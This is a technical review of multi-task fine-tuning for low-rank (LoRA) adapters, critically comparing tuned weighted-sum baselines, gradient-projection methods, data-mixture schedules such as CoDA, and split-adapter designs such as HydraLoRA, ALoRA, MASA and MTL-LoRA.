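Poor tuning of the baseline is a serious possibility, because two large studies in 2022 found that it explained much of the apparent benefit of such methods in other networks. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, keeping the models small to make interference worse. For the plain weighted sum, they tried nine ratios of the two languages and six learning rates, for a total of 54 models per language pair. They compared these with PCGrad, GradNorm and three other methods, tuning the learning rate for each and using the same batch size and number of steps.

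For French and Chinese, every special method fell on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. The methods favored different languages, but a suitable fixed ratio could match any of them. For French and Romanian, where French had 67 times as much data, a fixed ratio of about 3 to 7 beat all the special methods on both languages. Those methods had weighted the two languages almost equally.

Xin and colleagues found a similar pattern on CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The average error was 9.23 percent for the weighted sum and 9.35 percent for PCGrad. Published errors for PCGrad on CelebA range from 8.69 to 10.01 percent, so the experimental set-up affects the error far more than the choice between these two methods.

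They also found that moving a grid of three widely spaced learning rates up or down changed the best score six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. A new method can therefore seem to win consistently over several seeds just because the grid happened to suit it.

Kurin and colleagues restricted the baseline further by giving every task a weight of one. They tuned only standard techniques from single-task training, such as weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and early stopping. Across three image benchmarks and two sets of robot-arm tasks, no special method consistently beat this baseline. On the set of ten robot-arm tasks, ordinary training matched PCGrad after better handling of the rewards and other standard fixes, which casts doubt on one of PCGrad's most impressive early results.

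They suggest that the special methods work partly by reducing overfitting. On CelebA, without the usual measures against overfitting, those methods began to overfit later than training on the plain sum did, but stopping training on the plain sum earlier gave comparable results. They acknowledge that this explanation is only partial.

The special methods can also be slow. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch as the plain sum on CelebA, and on 50 robot-arm tasks a run took more than a week instead of 15 hours. In the translation experiments, methods that need a gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues found that using the same time to train a deeper model improved results in both languages. The overhead is less of a concern for adapters, whose gradients take little memory to store, and the 1.4-fold increase for Ortho-LoRA is modest.

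### The cost of finding good weights

The usual reply is that a tuned weighted sum takes little compute only after someone has found the weights. Xin and colleagues concede that their grid search is computationally prohibitive. Varying the tasks' shares in steps of 10 percent gives nine combinations for two tasks and 126 for five, or 756 runs if each of the 126 is tried at six learning rates. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* notes that this search grows exponentially with the number of tasks, and proposes two ways to reduce the compute it needs. One is to search on a smaller model of the same family, because good weights tend to stay good as the model grows. The other is population-based training, in which several models train at once and the weights of the better ones replace those of the worse.

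In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) try to find the task weights within a single run. They first trained networks with 19 random sets of task weights and found that the best sets made the task gradients similar in length. Reweighting can't change the angle between two gradients, so good weights must help in some way other than removing conflict. AutoScale spends the first fifth of training looking for weights that make the gradients well balanced, then keeps them fixed for the rest.

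The table shows the average percentage drop in performance compared with separate networks for AutoScale's best version and several alternatives. A negative number means the joint network did better.

| Method | NuScenes (driving) | CityScapes (streets) | NYUv2 (indoor scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Best of 20 searched weights | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 |
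| GradNorm | 1.07 | 12.11 | 0.96 |
| AutoScale | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 |

AutoScale performed almost as well as the searched weights, and its steps took about half as long as PCGrad's on the two driving datasets. Skipping the search can save a lot of time, since a search takes 20 runs and each run on NuScenes takes 156 hours. The results for the searched weights are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 20 trials. On NYUv2, another gradient method, FairGrad, did slightly better than AutoScale.

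The CityScapes scores also show that equal weights are not always good enough. Xin and colleagues reached the same conclusion on a two-task version of that dataset, where one loss was about ten times the other, and noted that this contradicts Kurin and colleagues. The safer conclusion from the two 2022 studies is that both the weights and the regularization need tuning.

### When there is little conflict to remove

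Projection can't help if the gradients barely conflict. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks both to draw colored grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them, and removed varying amounts of the conflict between the two tasks. Removing all of it changed the average score by −0.002, while scores from different random seeds varied by 0.037. PCGrad, a projection method, scored 0.820, and simply summing the gradients scored 0.814. But the average conflict was only 0.005 to begin with, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that conflict strongly.

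Tasks may still interfere in such cases. *Routing Is Not Enough* measured an average cosine of −0.002 between the adapter gradients for code and biomedical text, yet replacing half the code examples with biomedical text raised perplexity on code from 392 to 1,075. Projection would have almost nothing to remove here. However, if each gradient came from only a few examples, noise could have hidden a larger conflict.

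Some of the harm also came from having less code to learn from. In the paper's test of code and mathematics on a different model, a half-and-half mixture raised code perplexity from 28.5 to 40.5. Training on the same reduced amount of code without the mathematics raised it to 35.4, which accounts for more than half of the increase. The remaining 5.1 points are consistent with interference.

### The missing test on low-rank adapters

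The 2022 studies trained whole networks, so their result might not hold for LoRA. Xin and colleagues point out that when every task's loss is convex, every point on the best trade-off curve minimizes some weighted sum of the task losses. LoRA's loss isn't convex in $A$ and $B$, even for one linear layer, because it depends on their product.

In the diag(3,1) example, a rank-1 adapter can serve one task perfectly and fail the other, or it can compromise, with errors of 4.5 and 0.5. A weighted sum of the errors is always lowest at one of the two extremes, except at one exact ratio of weights where all these solutions tie. Projection could stop at the compromise, because the tasks' gradients are exactly opposite there. This is a reason to test adapters separately, but it doesn't show that projection would find better compromises in practice.

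Zhang and colleagues came closest to such a test. Their rank-8 adapter for five domains averaged 66.5 with a fixed mixture tuned by grid search, 66.6 with PCGrad and 66.8 with GradNorm. These similar scores are consistent with the 2022 findings, but averages from one set of domains don't fully show how performance in one domain trades off against performance in another. Khan's emotion experiment, in which GradNorm nearly matched gradient surgery, is also consistent with those findings.

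No published study appears to have swept both task weights and learning rates for a joint adapter and compared the resulting trade-off curve with Ortho-LoRA's. For the three GLUE tasks, varying the task weights in steps of 10 percent at each of six learning rates would take 216 runs of a 125-million-parameter model. Many research groups could run this experiment, which would show whether Ortho-LoRA's 1.2-point gain remains when the baseline is well tuned.

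## Experiments that change how much each domain contributes

A simpler remedy is to change the data mixture without changing the adapter or its gradients. In one trial with a rank-8 adapter and five domains, the best fixed mixture scored one point higher than equal shares, and CoDA, a method that adjusts the shares during training, scored 2.5 points higher. Other studies also found that domains need different amounts of training, but gains from adjusting the mixture can shrink when another research group runs the method.

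### Proportional, uniform and temperature sampling

Proportional sampling draws from the pooled data at random, so a domain's share of the training examples matches its size. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same share. Temperature sampling is a compromise between the two. If domain $k$ has $n_k$ examples, its share is

$$p_k=\frac{n_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Sampling is proportional to domain size at $\tau=1$ and approaches uniform as $\tau$ grows. Suppose one domain has 90,000 examples and another has 10,000. At $\tau=2$ the formula replaces these sizes with their square roots, 300 and 100, so the shares are 75 and 25 percent. The table shows the case where training draws 100,000 examples in total.

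| Sampling | Share of large domain | Share of small domain | Average uses of each large-domain example | Average uses of each small-domain example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature, $\tau=2$ | 75% | 25% | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| Temperature, $\tau=5$ | 61% | 39% | 0.68 | 3.9 |
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 5 |

Uniform sampling thus repeats every small-domain example five times, which invites overfitting, and leaves at least 40,000 large-domain examples unused.

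### Loss weights and sampling shares

One can also keep proportional sampling and weight each domain's loss. To imitate $\tau=2$ in the example, the small domain's weight would be 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 and the large domain's 0.75/0.90 = 0.83. The average gradient is then the same as with temperature sampling. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods are equivalent when each step uses the whole dataset, but not when it uses a small batch. With proportional sampling, a batch of 16 has no example from the small domain 19 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent at $\tau=2$. The loss weight compensates by enlarging the gradients when the small domain does appear, which makes training noisier.

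They tested this on translation models with 40 million sentence pairs for French and 600,000 for Romanian. Models learned faster with temperature sampling than with the equivalent loss weights, but sampling at $\tau=3$ and $\tau=5$ led to overfitting on Romanian while French was still improving. They therefore suggest starting with a high temperature and lowering it to 1 partway through training.

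Loss weights also have an advantage, because they can strengthen a domain's influence without repeating its data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss on the same data raised the GSM8K score from 27.7 to 38.6 and the MMLU score slightly, from 31.4 to 32.3. Each figure comes from a single run, and pretraining a whole model differs from training an adapter, but the mathematics gain is large. A domain's best share of the data may differ from the best weight for its loss.

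### How CoDA sets the shares

CoDA, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, uses one number per domain for both. It starts with equal shares and then repeats these steps every 100 training steps:

1. Run the current adapter on 256 unlabeled examples from each domain and measure how confident its predictions are. The confidence $c_k$ is 1 when the model is certain of every next token and 0 when it considers all tokens equally likely. The remaining headroom is $h_k=1-c_k$.
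2. Measure how far $c_k$ has risen above its running average. Call this rise $v_k$, and set it to zero if confidence has fallen. The domain's learnability is $g_k=h_k(0.1+v_k)$.
3. Compute the affinity $A_{kj}$ of each pair of domains, which is the cosine between the recent shifts in their internal representations.
4. Find the shares $\pi_k$, adding up to 1, that maximize
$$\sum_k g_k\pi_k+\eta\sum_{k,j}A_{kj}\pi_k\pi_j-\lambda\sum_k\pi_k\log\pi_k.$$
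5. Use $\pi_k$ as both the domain's loss weight and its share of the data for the next 100 steps. Within each domain, keep only examples of middling difficulty, judged by the model's confidence.

The first term of the formula favors domains that still have room to improve, the second favors domains whose representations move together, and the third pulls the shares toward equality. Zhang and colleagues set both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.5. The solution satisfies

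$$\pi_k\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(\frac{g_k+2\eta\sum_j A_{kj}\pi_j}{\lambda}\right).$$

Confidence is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy here. Across domains and checkpoints, the two correlated at about 0.9, and confidence ranked the domains much better than training loss did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail if the model were confidently wrong about a whole domain.

With the published settings, headroom can change the shares only slightly. Suppose the model's confidence on code is 0.9 and has stopped rising, so $g$ is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. On knowledge, its confidence is 0.6 and has risen by 0.05, so $g$ is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. Without the affinity term, knowledge would get only about 1.1 times the share of code. The affinities have more influence. If $g$ were the same for every domain, the final affinities on Qwen-2.5-7B would produce shares of 28 percent for reasoning, 24 for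 mathematics, 19 for knowledge, 16 for medicine and 12 for code.

Using $\pi_k$ both to sample domains and to weight their losses might enlarge these differences. If CoDA samples one domain three times as often as another and also gives each of its examples three times the loss weight, that domain has nine times as much influence on the adapter. If CoDA instead averages the loss within each domain before applying the weights, the domain has only three times as much influence. The paper's description fits either method.

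Zhang and colleagues prove that if $2\eta\lVert A\rVert/\lambda$ is below 1, the best shares are unique and a simple iteration finds them. Here $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the affinity matrix can stretch a vector. They report about 0.7 for the full expression, but their published matrix gives about 3.5, or 1.5 without the 1s on its diagonal, so the proof doesn't cover their experiments. The experiments are probably unaffected, because the iteration still settles on an answer with this matrix when it starts from equal shares.

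### The trial on five domains

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on the same five domains and two models they used to measure gradient conflict. Every method used half of the pooled data, except one run that used all of it. The scores below are averages over the five domains and three random seeds. "DoReMi-style" refers to fixed shares chosen using a proxy model.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
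|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| Proportional | 65.7 | 54.7 |
| Temperature, $\tau=2$ | 66.0 | 55.1 |
| DoReMi-style | 66.4 | 55.5 |
| PCGrad | 66.6 | 55.7 |
| GradNorm | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| CoDA | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| All the data | 66.2 | 55.4 |

CoDA beat training on all the data by 1.8 points on both models. The second half of the data added little, which makes this result less surprising. On Qwen, proportional sampling with half the data came within 0.5 points of the full-data score. CoDA also took about 5.6 GPU-hours instead of 9, and it beat GradNorm by 0.8 or 0.9 points on three further models.

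All five domains improved over uniform sampling, by 2.1 to 3.0 points on Qwen. Code gained 2.8 points even though its share fell from about 20 percent to under 10. Code may have needed little further training and benefited from reduced interference, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. Zhang and colleagues write that the gains were largest in the domains with the most room to improve, but medicine, which had the lowest accuracy, gained the least.

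### Which parts of CoDA matter

To find out where the gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time.

| How CoDA sets the shares | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| Training loss | 66.1 | 55.1 |
| Headroom | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Headroom and learning speed | 67.3 | 56.2 |
| Headroom, speed and affinity | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| True accuracy gains and transfer, measured with labels | 68.3 | 57.5 |

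The affinity term adds 0.7 points on Qwen and 1.0 on Llama. Headroom and speed account for most of the gain, which is puzzling because they can change the shares only slightly under the published formula. The double use of $\pi_k$ may partly explain this.

CoDA's filter for examples of medium difficulty also helps. When Zhang and colleagues chose examples at random instead, CoDA's score on Qwen fell from 68.0 to 67.4. PCGrad and GradNorm, which scored 66.6 and 66.8, probably ran without such a filter. If so, 67.4 is the fairer score to compare with theirs, and the advantage from changing the domains' shares would be 0.6 to 0.8 points.

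They also ran two negative controls, tests in which the method should have no effect if their explanation is right. In the first, they applied CoDA to a single domain, whose share is always 100 percent. The gain was 0.1 points, compared with 2.5 for five domains, so the benefit seems to depend on having several domains to balance. In the second, they shuffled the affinities among the pairs of domains, and the gain from the affinity term vanished, so it matters which domains the controller treats as compatible.

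Neither control shows that the shares have to change during training. To test that, one could average CoDA's shares over a whole run and then train a new adapter with those averages held fixed. The closest available comparison is the best fixed mixture from a grid search, which scored 66.5 on Qwen. It had 24 percent knowledge, 22 mathematics, 14 code, 24 reasoning and 16 medicine, not far from the shares that the final affinities imply. CoDA without its filter scored 0.9 points higher, so changing the shares over time may well help, though the double weighting could also contribute. (The reported mixture can't come from the search as described, which varied the shares in steps of 10 percent.)

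### What the trial leaves open

The trial doesn't show whether CoDA removes negative transfer, because Zhang and colleagues scored their five separate adapters only after merging them into one. Plain averaging scored 64.9 on Qwen, and TIES, a merging method designed to reduce interference, scored 65.9. Merging can itself lower scores, so CoDA's joint adapter might match the separate adapters before merging or score lower than they do.

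The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage, because all methods shared one learning rate and batch size, while Zhang and colleagues tried several values of CoDA's own settings, $\eta$ and $\lambda$. On Qwen, changing $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered CoDA's score to 67.2, so a poor setting can remove most of its lead over GradNorm. Running three seeds does not rule out a tuning advantage, because Xin and colleagues found that learning rates can matter far more than the seed.

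No other group appears to have repeated the result. Zhang and colleagues promised to release their code but had not done so when the paper appeared.

### Other studies of fine-tuning mixtures

*mSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that domains stop benefiting from training at different times. It fine-tuned six models on ten question-answering datasets of equal size. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy on an algebra dataset peaked after 1.25 passes through the data, and accuracy on a science dataset after 2.75. The method trains on all the datasets until one starts to overfit, returns to the checkpoint that did best on that dataset, drops it and continues with the rest. This raised average accuracy from 61.9 to 63.7 percent. A simpler version, which finds all the stopping points in one run and then retrains from scratch, reached 63.4 percent. Both figures may be somewhat too high,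 because the researchers seem to have used the same validation questions to choose the stopping points and to report the scores.

The best mixture also depends on the amount of training data. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tried 21 mixtures of general instructions, mathematics and code at budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens, and the best shares differed between budgets. Shares tuned in a short trial run may therefore not suit a long one. In a separate test on medical questions, a mixture of 32 percent medical data and 68 percent general instructions scored 76.8 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the same amount of purely medical data. The difference is tiny, but it shows that replacing about two-thirds of a domain's data need not hurt performance in that domain.

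The studies agree less about equal shares. In *DynamixSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025), uniform sampling from 16 instruction datasets scored 46.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50.0 for proportional sampling. The datasets vary greatly in size, so uniform sampling repeated the small ones many times and skipped much of the large ones. Zhang and colleagues found a difference of only 0.2 points between the two methods. But Li, Liu and Xing found that equal token shares beat the original proportions of another collection by 2.5 points on a 70B model and 3.2 on a 32B model, while losing by 1.0 on an 8B model. About half of that collection was originally mathematics, so equalizing the shares may have corrected an excess.

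Shin and colleagues' own method resembles CoDA. It regularly estimates how much a training step on each dataset would lower the loss, then shifts the shares toward the datasets with the largest drops. It scored 52.6, 2.6 points more than proportional sampling. But when Koh and colleagues ran it on their ten datasets, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.2 points on average. Their test wasn't an exact replication. The method keeps its shares close to the datasets' original proportions, which helps most when the sizes are uneven, and their datasets were equal in size. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that CoDA's 2.5-point gain would carry over to other data.

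Methods differ on which domains to favor. CoDA gives more weight to domains where the model is uncertain. The automatic rule in *Beyond Data Schedule* does roughly the opposite and weights each domain by the inverse square root of its loss, because high-loss domains tend to have noisier gradients. Its final weight for mathematics was about 2.4 times that for knowledge, and it did nearly as well as the best fixed weights. The two rules may suit different situations, since a model trained from scratch has far more to learn than an adapter.

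With adapters, searching for a good mixture may take less compute. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) trains one LoRA adapter per domain and averages their weights in different proportions to predict the effect of training on different mixtures. Each candidate mixture then needs only a test run. The method relies on an average of separate adapters behaving like a jointly trained adapter. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the plain average of five adapters scored 64.9, fairly close to the 65.5 from joint training on equal shares. But the best and worst fixed mixtures in that trial differed by only a point, so an error of 0.6 could easily change which mixture looks best.

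## Experiments that split the adapter into shared and task-specific parts

Methods that change the gradients or the data mixture still train the same $A$ and $B$ on every task. Several designs instead keep shared knowledge in one part of the adapter and the differences between tasks in another. The best known, HydraLoRA, beat a plain adapter of the same size by 1.8 points on MMLU, but it is doubtful that separating the tasks caused the gain. Researchers also disagree about whether tasks should share $A$ or $B$.

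### HydraLoRA

In the design by Tian and colleagues, all tasks share one $A$ matrix, and several $B$ matrices, called heads, expand its output:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i B_iA.$$

A router computes the weights $\omega_i$, which are positive and add up to 1, from each input. The router alone determines how much each head contributes, and the adapter never receives a task label. Tian and colleagues choose the number of heads by clustering the training texts by vocabulary and counting the clusters. Using two, three or four heads made little difference.

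For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, $A$ and each head have 32,768 entries apiece. With three heads, the total is 131,072 parameters excluding the router, the same as a plain rank-16 adapter. The table compares designs on LLaMA2-7B. "Four rank-8 adapters" have the same total size as one rank-32 adapter. The code column gives the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt.

| Adapter | Trainable share of model | MMLU | Medicine | Law | Code | GSM8K |
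|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.062% | 43.22 | 41.59 | 37.85 | 15.67 | 18.24 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.124% | 45.45 | 43.10 | 39.64 | 16.71 | 20.32 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.248% | 46.59 | 44.32 | 40.81 | 17.12 | 20.67 |
| Four rank-8 adapters | 0.248% | 46.94 | 45.28 | 41.35 | 18.20 | 21.92 |
| HydraLoRA, rank 8, three heads | 0.124% | 47.22 | 45.71 | 42.18 | 18.31 | 22.27 |

HydraLoRA beats the rank-16 adapter by 1.6 to 2.6 points in every column, and it also beats the rank-32 adapter. Merely splitting a rank-32 adapter into four raises the MMLU score by only 0.35 points. Tian and colleagues see that gain as a sign of harmful interference in the unsplit adapter, but sampling error alone is around 0.4 points on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. The split adapters also did better in the other four columns, so a small real benefit is plausible. The paper doesn't fully explain how Tian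 and colleagues combined the split adapters. If they simply added the outputs, the result could represent exactly the same updates as one rank-32 adapter.

### Where HydraLoRA's gain comes from

When Tian and colleagues gave all heads equal weight, the MMLU score fell from 47.22 to 42.81, slightly below the plain rank-8 adapter. The algebra predicts this. With fixed equal weights,

$$\sum_i \tfrac1N B_iA=\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_i B_i\Big)A,$$

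and the average of several $B$ matrices is just another $B$ matrix. Extra heads are useless unless their weights change with the input.

Weights that change with the input make the adapter more flexible than any fixed product $BA$, even with only one task. This matters because each column in the table comes from separate training on one domain's data. HydraLoRA's gain over rank 16 was 1.95 points on GSM8K, where the adapter was trained only on school mathematics, and 1.77 on MMLU, where it was trained on varied instructions. If the heads worked mainly by separating tasks, one would expect the varied data to produce the larger gain.

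Tian and colleagues answer that every dataset contains hidden sub-tasks, which even experts may not recognize, and that these sub-tasks also interfere with one another. That may be true, but the claim makes their explanation hard to test, because a gain on any dataset would then count as reduced interference.

The HydraLoRA paper's one experiment with mixed tasks is inconclusive because the adapters differ in size. Both adapters were trained on ten groups of language tasks and tested on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. HydraLoRA scored 41.5 and plain LoRA scored 36.8. But HydraLoRA had eleven matrices (one $A$ and ten heads) and LoRA had two, so HydraLoRA trained 0.341 percent of the model's parameters and LoRA trained 0.062 percent. The paper doesn't test a plain LoRA adapter of equal size, which would have rank 44.

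The number of parameters alone can't explain the scores, since a mixture of 48 complete LoRA adapters, with almost nine times as many parameters as HydraLoRA, scored only 40.3. But because the test problems differ from the training tasks, the scores measure how well the model handles new tasks and provide little evidence of whether the ten groups interfered with one another.

### Why trained A matrices look alike

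Tian and colleagues chose to share $A$ after plotting the matrices of adapters trained separately on summarization, question answering and information extraction. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions with similar items close together. The $A$ matrices of the different adapters nearly coincided, while the $B$ matrices lay apart. The researchers took this to mean that $A$ captures what tasks have in common and $B$ what is specific to each.

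A simpler explanation is initialization. If two adapters use the same random seed, their $A$ matrices start out identical and will still look alike after training unless training moves them far. $B$ starts at zero, so everything in it comes from training. The plot's caption gives a single seed, 42, and Tian and colleagues themselves suggest that the difference between $A$ and $B$ is "an artifact of the initialization schemes".

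A control experiment in their appendix supports the same conclusion. They divided GSM8K at random into three parts and trained an adapter on each. The $A$ matrices again coincided and the $B$ matrices differed, although all three parts contained the same kind of problem. Differences between $B$ matrices therefore don't show that the adapters were trained on different tasks.

Ban and Ji tested the explanation directly by varying the seed. They trained rank-8 adapters on LLaMA2-7B for classification and for summarization, and compared the directions that the matrices use:

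$$\mathrm{Sim}(M_1,M_2)=\frac1r\lVert U_1^\top U_2\rVert_F^2.$$

The columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions each matrix uses. The measure is 1 when the two matrices use the same directions and 0 when all the directions in one are perpendicular to those in the other. It doesn't depend on which of the many equivalent pairs $A$ and $B$ represents the update. Two random sets of 8 directions in 4096 dimensions would score about 8/4096, or 0.002.

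The $A$ matrices for the two tasks were very similar when the adapters shared a seed. Adapters with different seeds had $A$ matrices with little in common, even when trained on the same task. $B$ was less sensitive to the seed, and $B$ matrices from different tasks were more alike than the $A$ matrices. Ban and Ji also found that $A$ ended training close to where it began. They saw the same pattern in adapters trained on two differently mixed datasets. The similarity between $A$ matrices that inspired HydraLoRA thus seems to come mostly from identical initialization.

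This removes the original argument for sharing $A$, but sharing it is still possible. *TLoRA* (2026) cites earlier work on LoRA-FA, a variant that freezes $A$ at its random starting values and trains only $B$, with results comparable to ordinary LoRA. If almost any $A$ works, tasks can share one with little loss in performance, even though it holds no common knowledge.

Ban and Ji draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that tasks meant to learn from one another should share $B$ because it holds most of what an adapter learns. In their federated experiment, eight parties each trained on one language task and exchanged either their $A$ matrices or their $B$ matrices. Ban and Ji then tested every party's model on all eight tasks. The average score was 44.3 when the parties exchanged $A$ and 66.3 when they exchanged $B$.

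That is good evidence that $B$ carries the learned knowledge, but weaker evidence about joint training, where each head can learn from every task through the router and no knowledge has to be passed between parties. When Ban and Ji tested the parties only on their own tasks, exchanging $B$ was better by just 1.4 points with LLaMA2-7B and 0.6 with Qwen2-7B.

### Several A matrices and one B

Ban and Ji's design, ALoRA, turns HydraLoRA around:

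$$\Delta W=B\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_iA_i.$$

A router again sets the weights from the input. For a square layer, three $A$ matrices and one $B$ have as many parameters as one $A$ and three heads, but the two designs can handle different kinds of conflict between tasks. Two rank-1 examples, in which the router recognizes the task perfectly, show the difference.

In the diag(3,1) example, each task has its own input and needs a change to its own output. HydraLoRA can solve this with $A=(1,1)$ and one head for each output, but ALoRA can't because everything it adds is a multiple of the single column of $B$.

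Now suppose there is one output, and both tasks have inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ whose two numbers vary independently. Task 1 should add $x_1$ to the output and task 2 should add $x_2$. ALoRA can do this with $A_1=(1,0)$ and $A_2=(0,1)$. HydraLoRA can't, because its single $A$ reduces every input to one number before it reaches the heads, and the heads can't recover both $x_1$ and $x_2$ from that number.

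So sharing $A$ should work better when tasks use the same input features to make different changes, and sharing $B$ when they use different features to make similar changes. We can only learn from experiments which case is more common in language models.

Ban and Ji measured gradients in LLaMA3-8B, trained on commonsense questions with either one $A$ and three heads or three $A$ matrices and one $B$. The shared $A$ received gradients close to zero, while the shared $B$ received much larger ones. Sharing $A$ also led to more conflicts between the heads' contributions to the gradient. They call the result "lazy learning" and suggest that conflicting updates keep a shared $A$ from learning.

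Their own earlier experiment casts doubt on that cause. In an ordinary adapter trained on summarization alone, $A$ also stayed near its starting point, although there were no other heads to conflict with. The gradient for $A$ may be small because $B$ is small, since that gradient is multiplied by $B^\top$. Adam-type optimizers also largely cancel differences in gradient size, so a small gradient need not mean slow learning.

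The benchmark results favor ALoRA, but only slightly. Plain LoRA had rank 16 here, to match the other two designs in size.

| Tasks | Model | Separate | LoRA | HydraLoRA | ALoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 commonsense sets | LLaMA3-8B | 84.90 | 83.64 | 84.57 | 84.81 |
| 8 commonsense sets | Qwen2-7B | 87.27 | 85.96 | 86.09 | 86.47 |
| 8 commonsense sets | Qwen2.5-14B | – | – | 89.50 | 89.59 |
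| 8 language tasks | LLaMA2-7B | 63.36 | 61.67 | 66.45 | 67.13 |
| 8 language tasks | Qwen2-7B | 76.16 | 79.60 | 80.03 | 80.46 |
| 5 mathematics sets | uncertain | 68.00 | 71.38 | 71.04 | 71.62 |

ALoRA scores higher than HydraLoRA in all six rows, by 0.09 to 0.68 points. The consistency suggests a real difference, but the gaps are hardly large enough to settle a dispute about where adapters store knowledge. On Qwen2-7B's commonsense sets, for instance, HydraLoRA trails by 0.38 points, while its own score varied by 0.42 between runs.

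ALoRA's gain over plain LoRA depends on the model. On the commonsense sets, ALoRA recovered 1.17 of the 1.26 points that joint training had lost with LLaMA3-8B, but only 0.51 of 1.31 with Qwen2-7B. Its largest lead, 5.5 points on the language tasks with LLaMA2-7B, comes entirely from paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. On the other six tasks, plain LoRA averaged 65.3 and ALoRA 65.0. The reading comprehension score also pulled plain LoRA below the separate adapters, so the same doubt about a bad training run applies here.

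### When several A matrices amount to one

A concurrent design shows how a change that looks structural can really be a change in tuning. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MASA*, argue that a single $A$ is a bottleneck, because it reduces every input to $r$ numbers whatever the heads do afterwards. They replace it with five $A$ matrices and one $B$. Unlike ALoRA, however, MASA has no router and simply adds the matrices:

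$$\Delta W=B\,(A_1+A_2+A_3+A_4+A_5).$$

The sum of five matrices is one matrix of the same shape. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the design is therefore functionally equivalent to a single $A$ and that the bottleneck remains. They attribute the benefit to easier training.

All five matrices receive the same gradient, so each training step moves their sum five times as far as it would move a single $A$. The sum also starts about $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as large. MASA therefore acts like a rank-8 adapter with five times the learning rate on $A$ and a larger starting value. It also shares the $A$ matrices between pairs of neighboring layers to save parameters. Because the gradients are identical, the differences between the five matrices stay almost exactly as they were at random initialization. The separate clusters in Dong and colleagues' t-SNE plot are thus probably differences between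 random projections, though the paper interprets them as specialization.

After training on varied instructions, MASA scored 59.62 on MMLU with LLaMA3-8B. Plain LoRA scored 57.61 at rank 8 and 58.54 at rank 16, and HydraLoRA scored 57.78. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, a rank-8 adapter with a higher learning rate for $A$. Accuracy rose as Dong and colleagues went from three $A$ matrices to five, then fell at six. Raising a learning rate past its best value might produce the same pattern, though the differences are small.

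### A small transformation for each task

MTL-LoRA, by Yang, Muhtar and colleagues, gives each task its own parameters in the narrow space between $A$ and $B$. All tasks share one $A$ and a few $B$ matrices. Task $t$ has a small $r$ by $r$ matrix $\Lambda_t$ and a set of weights $s_{t,i}$ for combining the $B$ matrices:

$$\Delta W_t=\sum_i s_{t,i}\,B_i\Lambda_tA.$$

Each $\Lambda_t$ starts as the identity matrix, so it initially has no effect. At rank 8 with three $B$ matrices, a new task adds only 64 + 3 = 67 parameters per adapted matrix.

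Even so, this is enough to solve the plus-and-minus example, where the same input must give +1 for one task and −1 for the other. At rank 1, setting $\Lambda_1=1$ and $\Lambda_2=-1$ solves it exactly. A router could not solve it if the inputs were truly identical, because it receives only the input, whereas MTL-LoRA is also given the task label.

On GLUE with LLaMA2-7B, MTL-LoRA averaged 89.96, compared with 88.87 for a plain joint adapter of the same size and 87.48 for separate adapters. About half of the 1.1-point gain over the joint adapter comes from one small dataset, MRPC, where the score rose from 86.0 to 90.2.

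The advertising data give stronger evidence, because the test set has two million examples. On MPT-7B, joint training with plain LoRA lowered the score on all 14 tasks compared with separate adapters. MTL-LoRA beat the separate adapters on all 14, averaging 87.62 against their 87.12, so a joint adapter could avoid the negative transfer. Two other designs that combine several adapter components did nearly as well, at 87.45 and 87.41, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the task matrices.

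An ablation on GLUE supports that interpretation. The average score was still 89.56 without the task matrices, but with several $B$ matrices and task-specific weights. It was 88.86 with the task matrices and only one $B$, no better than plain joint training. Each task in this experiment already had its own output layer, so there may have been few conflicts left for the task matrices to resolve. Using only one $B$ also removes parameters, which might explain some of the drop in score.

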